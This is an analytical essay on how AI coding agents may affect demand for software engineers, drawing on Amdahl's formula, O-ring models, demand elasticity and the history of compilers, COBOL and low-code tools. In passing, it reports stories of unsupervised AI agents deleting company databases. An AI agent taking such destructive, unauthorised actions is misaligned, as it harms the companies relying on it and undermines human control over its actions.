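Narayanan and Kapoor summarise these results as eight times the code and 30% more releases, but those figures come from different columns. Supervised agents produced eight times the code and 20% more releases, while all three tools combined produced seventeen times the code and 30% more releases. If lines of code stand for s and releases for the speedup, Amdahl's formula implies that coding was about 19% of the work for supervised agents and about 25% for all three tools combined. (The mixed pair gives 26%.) These shares are fairly close to what developers reported in surveys.

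The agreement is only rough, partly because lines of code don't measure speed. Agents write longer code than people do, so a developer with 8.4 times the lines hasn't done 8.4 times the coding. If commits are the better measure, supervised agents made coding 2.1 times faster, and the same 20% rise in releases implies that coding was 32% of the work.

The amount of work in a release also varies. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), teams that build coding agents publish a release every 7 to 14 commits on average, while Microsoft's code editor VS Code averages 421 commits per release. The estimated increase in releases also differed between tools. It was 29% for Claude Code users but close to zero for users of GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex.

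Released software isn't necessarily valuable to users, either. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total number of ratings that each month's new apps attracted. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or people may have no more time for apps than before; the data don't show which. Public registries of reusable code have also grown faster since agents arrived, but *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cautions that such counts don't establish how much of the new software is usable.

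Demirer and colleagues also fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor G, output at the next stage grows by

[0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3).

The exponents reflect an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of reviewing and assembling it. Unlike Amdahl's formula, the model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, so engineers don't use the hours they save on coding for review.

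Applying the formula five times to the 3.3-fold increase in code from autocomplete gives 9% more releases, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues observed. An infinite increase in code would also give about 9%, so in this model autocomplete already provides nearly all the gain available from faster coding alone.

Supervised agents exceed this limit, and the model, which was fitted to autocomplete, underpredicts their effect on files, commits and pull requests by roughly two-thirds. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also helping directly with those later stages. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving further along the chain as AI improves, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow. The adopters they studied all started using agents before the end of 2025, and the effect of Claude Code on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model that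 November. The figures therefore describe an early generation of agents and probably understate what current ones can do.

### Tasks whose qualities multiply

Amdahl's formula counts hours but not how well people use them. In the O-ring model of production, which the economist Michael Kremer introduced in 1993, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so failure at one of them ruins the product. Kremer named the model after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986, although almost every other part worked. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor on another consequence of this logic, which is that making one step more reliable makes improvements in every other step more valuable.

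*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed hours on the other tasks and does them better.

Suppose one engineer splits 40 hours a week among requirements, design, coding and review. A perfect product would earn $1 million a year. Actual earnings are that amount multiplied by the quality of each of the four tasks, scored from 0 to 1. The quality of a task rises with the time the engineer spends on it.

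| Tasks the engineer still does | Hours for each | Quality of each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.99 |

Without AI, the product earns 0.80⁴ of the maximum, or about $410,000. If AI writes the code at the engineer's quality of 0.80, the product earns 0.80 × 0.90³ of the maximum, or about $583,000. The gain comes entirely from the other three tasks, whose quality rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The engineer's work on those tasks also becomes more valuable. Raising the quality of the requirements by 0.01 is worth $6,480 a year, up from $5,120 without AI.

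Gans and Goldfarb conclude that one cannot judge each task separately, because automating one changes the return to automating the others. In the example, AI is worth using for a first task if its quality is above 0.56, even though the engineer's is 0.80. For a second task, AI's quality must be above 0.77, because the engineer now has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better. This could make the last human tasks look unusually resistant to automation even if they are no harder for AI than coding was.

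Gans and Goldfarb also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks at once, even if the machines improve smoothly. The engineer's salary can cause this. Suppose AI does all four tasks equally well and costs almost nothing, while the engineer earns $150,000. At an AI quality of 0.85, the company does best with AI on two tasks and the engineer on the other two. This earns $530,000 after salary, compared with $522,000 with AI alone. At a quality of 0.87, AI alone earns $573,000, compared with $562,000 with the engineer. This small improvement takes the engineer from two tasks to none because the company saves the salary only by automating all four.

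The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a rise in the value of engineers' work is weak evidence against P2. The engineer's work is worth more just before the company dismisses the engineer than it was before the company had any AI. Gans and Goldfarb are still right that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another like this.

Economists have applied the same reasoning to whole economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects growth to accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

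### Deciding what to build and answering for it

Narayanan and Kapoor describe software engineering as a sandwich with three layers. Engineers decide what to build, execute the decision by designing and coding, and deliver the result, which includes testing, integration and maintenance. AI has compressed the middle layer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models will not compress the other two, because those layers do not remain on account of AI's limited capability.

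Engineers must weigh users' needs, the market, their organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation when they make decisions. AI will be able to make more of these decisions as it improves. But once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can get the same decision just as cheaply, so it no longer gives anyone an advantage. People then compete on decisions that AI cannot yet make. Narayanan and Kapoor see no end to this, because software keeps becoming more complex.

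This argument depends on AI's capability more than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Competition favors companies that rely on human decisions only while people make some of those decisions better than AI does. If AI made better decisions at every level, from the wording of an error message to the choice of market, a company that insisted on human decisions would lose to one that didn't. More complex software would not protect the human role, since AI might handle the complexity better too.

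Narayanan and Kapoor make a different argument about delivery. They argue that today's AI is so unreliable that a team that ships important code without understanding it endangers its customers and itself. If AI becomes reliable, societies could still insist on human accountability, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that liability rules and industry-specific regulation already require much of this. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. Some people think human control will be too expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stories of unsupervised agents deleting company databases spread because such carelessness is still unusual.

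Both outer layers require engineers to understand the system, and agents don't remove that work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a collection of coding sessions recorded by volunteers, in which 19% of requests were for help understanding existing code and 13% were for new code. The volunteers may not be typical, but their requests fit Narayanan and Kapoor's own experience that supervising agents takes a surprising amount of time.

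In the 1980s, long before coding agents, the computer scientist Fred Brooks separated the accidental difficulties of programming, such as clumsy languages, from the essential difficulty of specifying what a program should do. He argued that better tools reduce only the accidental difficulties and so cannot make programmers ten times as productive. In Amdahl's terms, he was claiming that p is below 0.9.

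### The case that AI will take over the rest

Someone who expects the profession to disappear can accept this arithmetic and still reject the conclusion usually drawn from it. Amdahl's ceiling holds only for a fixed p, but p grows whenever AI learns another task. Specification, review and operations are tasks too, and agents already do some of each.

Review is an example. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Conversations where people reviewed other people's code led to related changes more often than conversations that involved AI agents. Agents therefore seem to be less effective reviewers so far, but better models have repeatedly reduced similar performance gaps in coding.

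Operations may depend more on permission. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) reports that lack of access held agents back more than poor reasoning did. At the company it describes, five developers maintain about 406,000 lines of code and release new versions on most business days. For each significant change, one engineer gives Claude Code a short specification and a test that the new code must pass. If access is the main obstacle, the company can grant it without waiting for a better model. Caution is still warranted because an AI agent built the first version of the system, and many of its defects appeared only in real use.

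Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring ones as a chain. A firm may give AI a step that people do better if it lies in the middle of a chain. For example, an engineer might choose better test cases than an agent, but the improvement might not justify stopping the agent to wait for the engineer. The researchers also found that, in existing workflows, AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the steps next to it.

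Bottlenecks also attract investment. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve as they gain data and tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as in the weak-link models. The economy still becomes fully automated in the long run, because capital flows towards tasks where data are scarce. This result requires machines to improve without limit at every task, an assumption that a sceptic about specification would dispute.

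Removing a bottleneck raises output more when fewer remain. By Amdahl's formula, automating the first 5% of the work so that it takes no time raises output by only about 5%. Automating 90% raises it tenfold, 95% twentyfold, and 99% a hundredfold. Small gains so far could therefore still be followed by very large ones, and companies have more reason to automate the last tasks than they had to automate the first.

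Even people who take weak links seriously disagree about how soon this will happen. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to the weight economists give bottlenecks. In the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he or she thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider.

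Accountability can rest with a firm. When faulty software harms customers, they normally seek compensation from the company that sold it, and rarely from the engineer who wrote it. In most countries, software engineers don't need a licence. A company could answer for its agents' mistakes as it now does for its employees', and buy insurance against them. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a company can pay for damage but still needs someone who understands the system to prevent it. This is a good objection while agents are unreliable. If agents came to understand the system better than any employee, only law, custom or the company's own policy would still require an engineer.

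### Facts, laws and choices

P1 and P4 are empirical claims, P1 about what AI can do and P4 about customers. P3 depends on employers' choices, which law can restrict. P2 combines all of these, because a task can need a person for several reasons.

| Why the task needs a person | What would end the need | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| AI does it worse | Better models | Empirical |
| AI lacks access to data or live systems | Permission from the company | Choice |
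| Customers want a person to answer for it | New habits, contracts or insurance | Choice |
| The law requires a person | New legislation | Law |

Benchmarks provide evidence only about the first row. Faster progress in AI would not directly change the other three, although companies and legislators might relax their rules after good results or tighten them after a serious accident. A forecaster who relies on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about accountability is therefore making a political forecast as well as a technical one.

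Even a strict law would protect the task better than the jobs. If the law required a qualified engineer to approve every new feature, P2 would be false. But if approval takes one hour and a feature used to take 40 hours of engineering, a company would have to sell 40 times as much software to keep all its engineers.

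## Whether cheaper software means more or fewer engineers

Under P4, demand for software grows too little to keep people employed. Whether this holds depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how much more software customers buy when AI makes it cheaper.

### The break-even elasticity

Suppose that each engineer's output rises by a factor A and that the price of software falls in proportion, to 1/A of its old level. If demand has a constant elasticity e, customers buy A^e times as much. Each unit takes 1/A as much labour as before, so the number of engineers changes by a factor of

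A^e × 1/A = A^(e − 1).

Productivity growth therefore creates jobs if e is above 1 and destroys them if e is below 1. Bessen (2018) derives this condition in *AI and Jobs*. In the previous section's example, AI that did 40% of the work ten times faster raised output 1.56-fold, which would cut the price by 36%.

| Elasticity | Engineers if output per engineer rises 1.56-fold | Engineers if it rises tenfold |
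|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% fewer | 68% fewer |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 25% more | 3.2 times as many |

Better AI makes the change in the number of engineering jobs larger, whether it is a gain or a loss, so forecasters can't tell from the speed of AI progress alone whether the profession will grow or shrink. "Software" here means newly developed programs and features rather than copies, since a company can sell a million more copies of an app without hiring more engineers.

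### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that customers get the whole saving. If software companies keep half of it as profit, the price falls by 18% instead of 36%. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 35% instead of 95%, and employment falls by 14% instead of rising by 25%. The result is the same if companies pass on the whole saving but engineers' pay makes up only half the price, and the rest covers sales staff, servers and other costs that AI doesn't change.

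In general, with s as the share of the price that goes to engineers and φ as the share of the saving that customers receive, a small rise in productivity creates jobs only if

e × s × φ > 1.

The elasticity of demand needed to keep everyone employed also depends on what the agents cost. In the earlier example, the company had to sell twice as many features to keep all 100 engineers. If the agents cost $200 per feature, this requires an elasticity of about 1.2. If they cost $1,800, the price hardly falls, and the required elasticity is above 13.

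If AI makes software more useful, customers buy more of it at any given price, and employment can grow even when e is below 1. Less reliable software would have the opposite effect. A shortage of engineers would raise their pay and cancel part of the fall in software prices.

### Cotton, steel and cars

Elasticity also changes over time. Bessen explains this by noting that people value different uses of a product differently. Someone might pay a high price for a first set of clothes but buy cotton curtains only when cloth is cheap. When cloth is too expensive for most uses, a price cut leads people to buy it for many new ones. Once people have cloth for nearly everything they want, a further cut increases demand only a little.

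In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold and consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so employment grew. In 1958 the broadwoven textile industry still had more than 300,000 production workers, but by 2011 it had 16,000. The number in steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000 over the same period. Bessen attributes some of these losses to trade, especially since the mid-1990s, but most to technology and changing demand. The table gives his estimates of the elasticity of demand at the beginning and end of each industry's data.

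| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The model closely fits the history of all three industries, but the pattern it shows is partly built into its assumptions. Bessen assumed that the values people place on different uses follow a lognormal distribution, which makes the elasticity always fall as the price falls. The data determine when it drops below 1. A Pareto distribution would keep the elasticity constant. Evidence from three manufacturing industries also can't establish which distribution describes software, and Bessen says there is no guarantee that AI will serve similar markets.

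If software follows the same path, fast progress could shorten it considerably. Cotton took more than a century to go from growth to decline. With an exponential distribution, which Bessen also considers, the elasticity is proportional to the price. Starting from an elasticity of 3, employment peaks at about 2.5 times its original level when productivity has tripled. It returns to its original level when productivity has risen 17-fold, and keeps falling after that. Bessen expected elasticities to change slowly over the next 10 or 20 years where AI served the same markets as earlier software, though he warned that rapidly falling costs would reduce them.

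### Bank tellers before and after 2010

Cash machines are the usual example of automation that did not eliminate jobs. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that they reduced the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more urban branches to compete for customers. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling financial services.

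Together, these two figures imply about 7% fewer tellers in urban branches, so the new branches offset most but not all of the loss there. Congress also contributed to the growth in branches when it removed most restrictions on interstate branches in 1994. Nationally, the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School.

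The number of US bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, the Richmond Fed (2025) reports. There were 520,500 tellers in 2014, when official forecasters expected about 480,000 to remain in 2024, according to the trade publication CUInsight. By 2025 there were 339,200. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further 13% fall by 2035. It attributes the decline mainly to online banking, which reduces branch visits, and to machines that let each branch manage with fewer tellers.

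Bank tellers had survived the cash machine as of 2010, which was good evidence about that machine's effect on their jobs but little evidence about the smartphone's. Likewise, if engineers keep their jobs while agents write code, that won't show that they would keep them if customers no longer needed separate applications.

### The missing estimate

There is no good estimate of the elasticity of demand for software or for engineers' work. Economists have detailed figures for groceries because supermarkets share checkout scanner data, but the technology news site Silicon Canals notes that nothing equivalent exists for software engineering. The economist Alex Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect better economic data, according to The Argument.

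The closest substitute comes from *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026). Bessen found that inflation-adjusted US software output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022, then by 6.0% a year until 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so employment rose. He concludes that demand has been elastic enough for productivity gains to create jobs, and he doubts that a further 50% improvement would have a different effect.

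Dividing 9.3 by 3.9 gives 2.4, which would be a high elasticity, but this figure is correct only if falling prices caused all the growth. Incomes also rose over these decades, and smartphones and the internet created uses for software that would have attracted buyers even if prices had not fallen. The table shows three combinations that fit the same history, assuming prices fall as fast as productivity rises. The last column gives annual job growth if AI then raises productivity growth to 20% a year.

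| Elasticity | Growth in demand at constant prices | Job growth with productivity up 3.9% a year | Job growth with productivity up 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 5% | −3% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2.4 | 0% | 5% | 28% |

Past job growth is therefore compatible with an elasticity well below 1. This weakens an argument by Narayanan and Kapoor, who call software highly "price elastic" and cite the growth of US programmer employment from almost nothing around 1950 to millions today. That growth shows that demand has outpaced productivity so far. It doesn't show how much of the demand came from lower prices, which becomes important when productivity rises suddenly.

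Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, come closer to isolating the effect of AI. They studied 5,414 multinational firms whose GitHub contracts came up for review on schedules set before Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, existed. Firms with early reviews were more likely to adopt Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their growth. After a year, firms that adopted Copilot because of an early review were hiring 29% fewer technical workers per quarter, while their total technical headcount had not changed. Any increase in the software they produced over that year therefore did not offset the labour they saved on new hires.

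This is some evidence for P4, but a year is little time to plan and sell new products. The fall in costs was also probably small, because the results only cover up to mid-2025, when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions. Raymond and Dillon also caution that the result for individual firms may not hold for the whole market. Applicants these firms turned away could find work elsewhere, and firms that expanded could do so by taking customers from competitors.

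### How much more software people want

Narayanan and Kapoor compare software with food. Farm employment collapsed because people can eat only so much, and even a 25% increase in calories led to an obesity epidemic. The amount of software, by contrast, has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. People now use AI to create small, single-use tools that nobody would have paid an engineer to write.

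In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Laurie Voss thinks the websites of dentists, insurers, schools and government departments are bad because these organisations can't afford better ones at current prices. Many small businesses still run on a spreadsheet, a group chat and an employee with a good memory. Voss claims that demand for software has no upper bound, but only for the next ten years, and admits that this is a very big assumption.

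In Bessen's terms, Voss's dentists are potential customers whom high prices still exclude, as they once excluded buyers of cotton curtains. A dentist who would pay $2,000 for a better booking system won't buy one at $20,000, or even after a 36% price cut, but would buy one after a tenfold cut. If many buyers are in this position, modest productivity gains could reduce the number of engineering jobs even though much larger gains would increase it.

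Voss also argues that developers wouldn't earn so much if demand were limited. But high pay shows only that engineers are scarce relative to today's demand, not how much more software people would buy at a lower price.

The evidence from consumer apps suggests saturation. New App Store releases rose by 30% in 2025, but downloads rose by only 3%, according to figures quoted in Stannard's *Escaping the LLM Coding Rat Race*. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern across four major marketplaces. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for limited attention, whereas businesses have many processes that people still carry out without software. This is plausible, and if it is right, a single elasticity for all software would be misleading. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how falling costs make new applications worthwhile, but leaves open whether total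 demand will grow more than proportionally.

### Who builds the extra software

Software production could boom without creating more jobs for engineers. Whenever Schmidt (2026) discusses the future of software development, he hears that more efficient developers will produce more software and therefore need more colleagues, and he disagrees. This argument is often called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased coal consumption. Jevons's observation about coal doesn't establish who will do the extra work when software gets cheaper.

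With productivity up 1.56-fold and an elasticity of 1.5, the hours people spend on software rise by 25%. If engineers do less than 80% of those hours, there are fewer engineering jobs than before. Customers may do some of the rest. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functionality with coding agents.

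The survey doesn't show who built the software. Most software engineers already work at companies outside the software industry, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, so some of the work may only have moved from vendors' engineers to customers' engineers. The US national accounts also don't show a general shift away from buying software. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But the accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they wouldn't count extra programs that the same staff built with agents.

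To support their bet against outsiders, Narayanan and Kapoor note that people had the same hope for earlier languages such as COBOL and SQL. They concede that the distinction may be partly semantic, and that today's engineers may not be the ones who adapt best to the new roles. Fortune (2026) cites accounting as a precedent for such a shift, since software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the wider industry grew. Voss expects the surviving work to be called "product engineering", so any growth may appear under that title.

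Agents could also do the extra work largely by themselves. In the autumn of 2026, the open-source Craft project produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days for alternatives to products such as Photoshop and Excel. The project instructs its agents to work autonomously and ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets. In its roadmaps, it rates the typical application as only half ready for real work, so its output is better evidence of how fast agents can produce code than of how fast they can produce usable software.

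*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI can fill jobs itself. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, although the simple formula would predict more jobs. At an elasticity of 4, it rises by only 0.7 points, because firms expand enough to take on AI without replacing people. The numbers depend on the simulation's settings, but the break-even point is generally higher when AI can take new positions, because growth in output then creates less human work.

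### When little human work is left

If AI does every task, engineers' hours per unit of software fall to zero and demand no longer affects how many engineers are needed, as Bessen acknowledges. Yet when e is above 1, the formula A^(e − 1) wrongly predicts ever more engineers as A rises. The formula treats engineers' pay as the whole price, but as their hours per unit shrink, the cost of running the AI becomes a larger part of what customers pay.

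Suppose that AI costs 10% of the old price per unit of software and that the elasticity stays at 1.5.

| Engineers' hours per unit | Price | Software bought | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (before AI) | 100% | 1 | 100 |
| 20% | 30% | 6.1 | 122 |
| 10% | 20% | 11.2 | 112 |
| 5% | 15% | 17.2 | 86 |
| 1% | 11% | 27.4 | 27 |
| 0% | 10% | 31.6 | 0 |

Employment peaks when engineers' pay is two-thirds of the price of software and then declines, even though people still have tasks to do and customers keep buying more. Cheaper AI would delay the decline. If AI cost 1% of the old price, employment would peak at nearly four times its original level, after engineers' hours per unit of software had fallen by 98%. That would require demand to stay just as elastic while the price fell by 97%, and demand for cotton, steel and cars did not.

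## How earlier automation changed programming

Programmers have automated parts of their own work since the early 1950s, and new tools have often come with predictions that companies would soon need few programmers or none. Enough time has passed to check these predictions, so they are a test of whether automating programming tasks eliminates the profession.

### The first compilers

Early programmers wrote out each elementary step of a calculation in the computer's own code. Grace Hopper, a mathematician who worked on UNIVAC, one of the first commercial computers, wanted the machine to do much of this work. In *The Education of a Computer* (1952), she proposed that a mathematician choose ready-made routines from a catalogue and that a program called a compiler assemble them. She expected that, with a well-stocked library of routines, programming would take hours rather than weeks, so that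 the programmer "may return to being a mathematician".

Hopper (1955), in *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, described an analyst who defined the problem, a programmer who drew flow charts for a particular computer, and a coder who turned the charts into instructions. She wrote that automatic coding might someday "replace the coder or release him to become a programmer". Hopper put coding and debugging at 15% of the time it took to prepare a problem. By Amdahl's formula, even making both instant would have made preparation only 1.18 times faster. She also warned that telling a computer to "write my payroll checks" and pushing a button was still science fiction.

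At the time, programmers cost a computer centre at least as much as the computer did, and their share of the bill would grow as computers got cheaper. In a preliminary report on FORTRAN, a language in which scientists could write formulas much as they would on paper, IBM (1954) predicted that the language "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and so more than halve the cost of solving a problem. Others also thought that these tasks were ready for automation. *Digital Computers Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), the notes for a summer course at MIT, listed eight steps in preparing a program and called coding, typing and debugging essentially routine.

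IBM estimated that coding and debugging took more than three-quarters of the time from start to finish, compared with Hopper's 15% of preparation time. Modern surveys of coding time differ just as widely, probably for similar reasons. Hopper counted detailed flow charts as programming rather than coding, although a good compiler makes many of them unnecessary. IBM was also thinking of scientific problems, which a few equations might define completely, while Hopper included business problems, where someone first had to write down a procedure that covered every eventuality.

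IBM released FORTRAN in April 1957. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a 47-statement program in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that coding it by hand might have taken three days, plus time for debugging. With eight-hour days, that is a sixfold saving, though Backus and colleagues conceded that a single example chosen by a system's own designers is seldom a good measure. FORTRAN did not eliminate debugging, since the first results were wrong and the programmer had to find his own mistake. IBM's *Fortran Programmer's Primer* promised, more modestly, to relieve programmers of a good deal of "clerical" work.

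According to Backus's *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), by the autumn of 1958 FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so computers it was designed for. Measured by the share of code produced, most of the work had been automated within about 18 months. Programmers had widely believed this was impossible. Their doubts were justified for earlier systems, which made computers run five to ten times slower even though promoters credited them with an almost human understanding of users' needs. Backus, who led the project, admitted that his team had been "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging.

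As compilers spread, the separate job of coder largely disappeared, as Hopper had thought it might. There are no good figures for how many coders became programmers. Programming grew, because someone still had to decide how each program should work and far more organisations could afford to use a computer.

### COBOL and its intended readers

Hopper had predicted that business users would get a language close to plain English. She recognized that while the sine of x means the same everywhere, "gross pay" would probably need a different routine at every company. In 1959 a group of computer manufacturers and large users in industry and government began designing such a language, COBOL. *COBOL*, a university teaching page, describes the aim as a language that novice programmers could use and managers could read.

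A manager can read the COBOL line SUBTRACT TAX FROM GROSS-PAY GIVING NET-PAY, but can't tell from it whether the program has calculated the tax correctly for someone who changed jobs in the middle of the month. In *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science* (1985), Shneiderman remarked that what a program means is at least as challenging as how it is written, and that nobody who had written a serious payroll program would call it simple.

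Managers did not take over programming after COBOL was introduced. Shneiderman credited the language with an enormous expansion of business computing, which raised the demand for programmers. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, and cheaper computers must have contributed too.

### Programs without programmers

*Application Development Without Programmers*, a book from the early 1980s by the consultant James Martin, argued that the number of computers was growing so much faster than the number of programmers that people would have to put most computers to work at least partly without programmers. Martin recommended fourth-generation languages, in which a user describes the result, such as a list of all customers in Ohio who owe more than $500, and the system works out the steps. These languages automated much of the work of writing reports.

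The forecast came true in part, though largely through another tool, the spreadsheet. Brooks (1986) observed in *No Silver Bullet* that office workers were routinely using spreadsheets and simple databases for many tasks that would once have needed a custom COBOL program. Many of these workers could not have written such a program. The number of professional programmers still kept rising, probably because spreadsheets replaced small programs while companies wanted ever larger systems.

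Brooks thought that ready-made packages mattered even more. In 1960, a company that had paid $2 million for a computer felt it could afford another $250,000 for its own payroll program. A company that bought a $50,000 office machine in the 1980s could not afford that, so it changed its payroll procedures to fit a package. One program could then serve thousands of companies, so programmers no longer wrote a separate one for each, even though payroll programming itself had not been automated. If coding agents make custom programs affordable again, some of this work could return, though agents might do it instead of people.

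Some people in the 1980s also forecast that artificial intelligence would transform programming. Many of these forecasts relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Brooks saw value in expert systems because he expected them to pass on the best programmers' knowledge to beginners, but he did not expect a tenfold gain. Someone would first have to find experts who could explain why they did things and turn their explanations into rules.

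Vendors of computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools promised that an analyst could draw diagrams of a system and let the tool generate the code. Chris Kemerer, who studied how companies adopted these tools, reported in 1992 that about 70% of the tools were unused a year after companies introduced them. One likely reason is that drawing a diagram detailed enough to generate a program takes about as much thought as writing the program. Fred Brooks had noticed that programmers drew their flow charts after writing the code.

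### Offshoring and low-code tools

In the 2000s, forecasters worried that programming jobs would move abroad. The research firm Forrester predicted in 2002 that 3.3 million US service jobs would do so by 2015, including nearly half a million in computing. In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder ranked occupations by how easily employers could move them abroad, and put computer programmers first. The reasoning was similar to the case for automation. If a company can write down exactly what a program must do, it can give the description to a cheaper supplier, whether a machine or a team in Bangalore.

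India's software industry grew rapidly, and the number of employed programmers in the United States fell sharply. But the number of software engineers rose by more than the number of programmers fell, and many of these engineers did work that was hard to specify in advance.

Low-code tools, which let people assemble an application on screen from ready-made parts, were the last major step in automating programming before coding agents. In 2021 the research firm Gartner predicted that 70% of companies' new applications would use low-code or no-code tools by 2025, up from less than 25% in 2020. Readers can infer little about jobs from such a forecast, because a form for booking a meeting room and a bank's payment system each count as one application. US employers had several hundred thousand more software developers in 2022 than in 2014, when the term "low-code" came into use.

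### Brooks's arithmetic

Brooks used his distinction between essential and accidental difficulties to explain why so many tools had disappointed. He thought the hard part of building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it". Working out how a dental clinic should treat late cancellations, with all the exceptions, is an essential difficulty. Compilers removed an accidental one by keeping track of where in the computer's memory the patient's name is stored.

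If p in Amdahl's formula is the accidental share of the work, a tenfold gain requires p to be at least nine-tenths. Brooks believed that essential work already took most of the time. That would put the accidental share below half, so even a tool that removed all accidental work could not double productivity.

Each tool that removes accidental work also leaves less of it for the next tool to remove. Brooks reported that most observers credited high-level languages, such as FORTRAN, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Suppose a program took 100 hours before compilers, and 10 of those hours were essential work. A fivefold gain cuts the total to 20 hours, but 10 of them are still essential, so removing all the remaining accidental work would only double productivity. A further tenfold gain would be possible only if the essential work took no more than 2 hours.

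The fivefold figure is a widely shared impression, and it doesn't fit Hopper's estimate. If coding and debugging had been only 15% of the work, speeding them up couldn't have raised productivity fivefold. Either Hopper's 15% was too low for most projects, or compilers also saved much of the effort of fitting a problem to a particular machine. She had counted that effort as the programmer's job, but in Brooks's terms much of it was accidental. Work that seems to need a skilled person can therefore turn out to be unnecessary once a better tool exists.

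Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part would stay hard:

- Complexity: hardly any two parts of a program are alike, and they interact.
- Conformity: programs have to fit institutions and other systems that people designed without any common principle.
- Changeability: users of successful software keep asking for more.
- Invisibility: no single drawing can show how a program is put together.

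These are good reasons to expect software to remain difficult, but they don't show that a person has to do the difficult part. Brooks came closest to that question when he discussed "automatic programming", which in the 1980s meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. It worked for sorting and for some differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem and specialists have rules for choosing a method. Brooks found it "hard even to imagine" how this could extend to ordinary software, which coding agents now routinely generate from short descriptions.

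Brooks's forecast was also narrower than its reputation. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within ten years, but he thought steady work on several fronts should eventually bring one. Some of that work addressed the essential difficulties. He thought clients could not specify a modern program correctly before trying some versions of it, so he recommended building quick prototypes. An agent that produces a prototype in an hour lets a clinic manager try several cancellation rules in an afternoon, which by Brooks's standard reduces essential work as well as accidental work.

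### Programmers and developers in the official figures

Since about 2000, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted computer programmers separately from software engineers, whom it now calls software developers. The table shows its estimates from employer surveys.

| Occupation | May 2000 | May 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 531,000 | 133,000 | −75% |
| Software developers | 639,000 | 1,535,000 | +140% |
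| Both together | 1,170,000 | 1,668,000 | +43% |
| All US occupations | 129.7 million | 147.9 million | +14% |

Three-quarters of the programming jobs had disappeared before coding agents came into use. Programmers' median pay in 2022 was $97,800, compared with $127,260 for developers. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the lower pay to employers seeing programming as grunt work.

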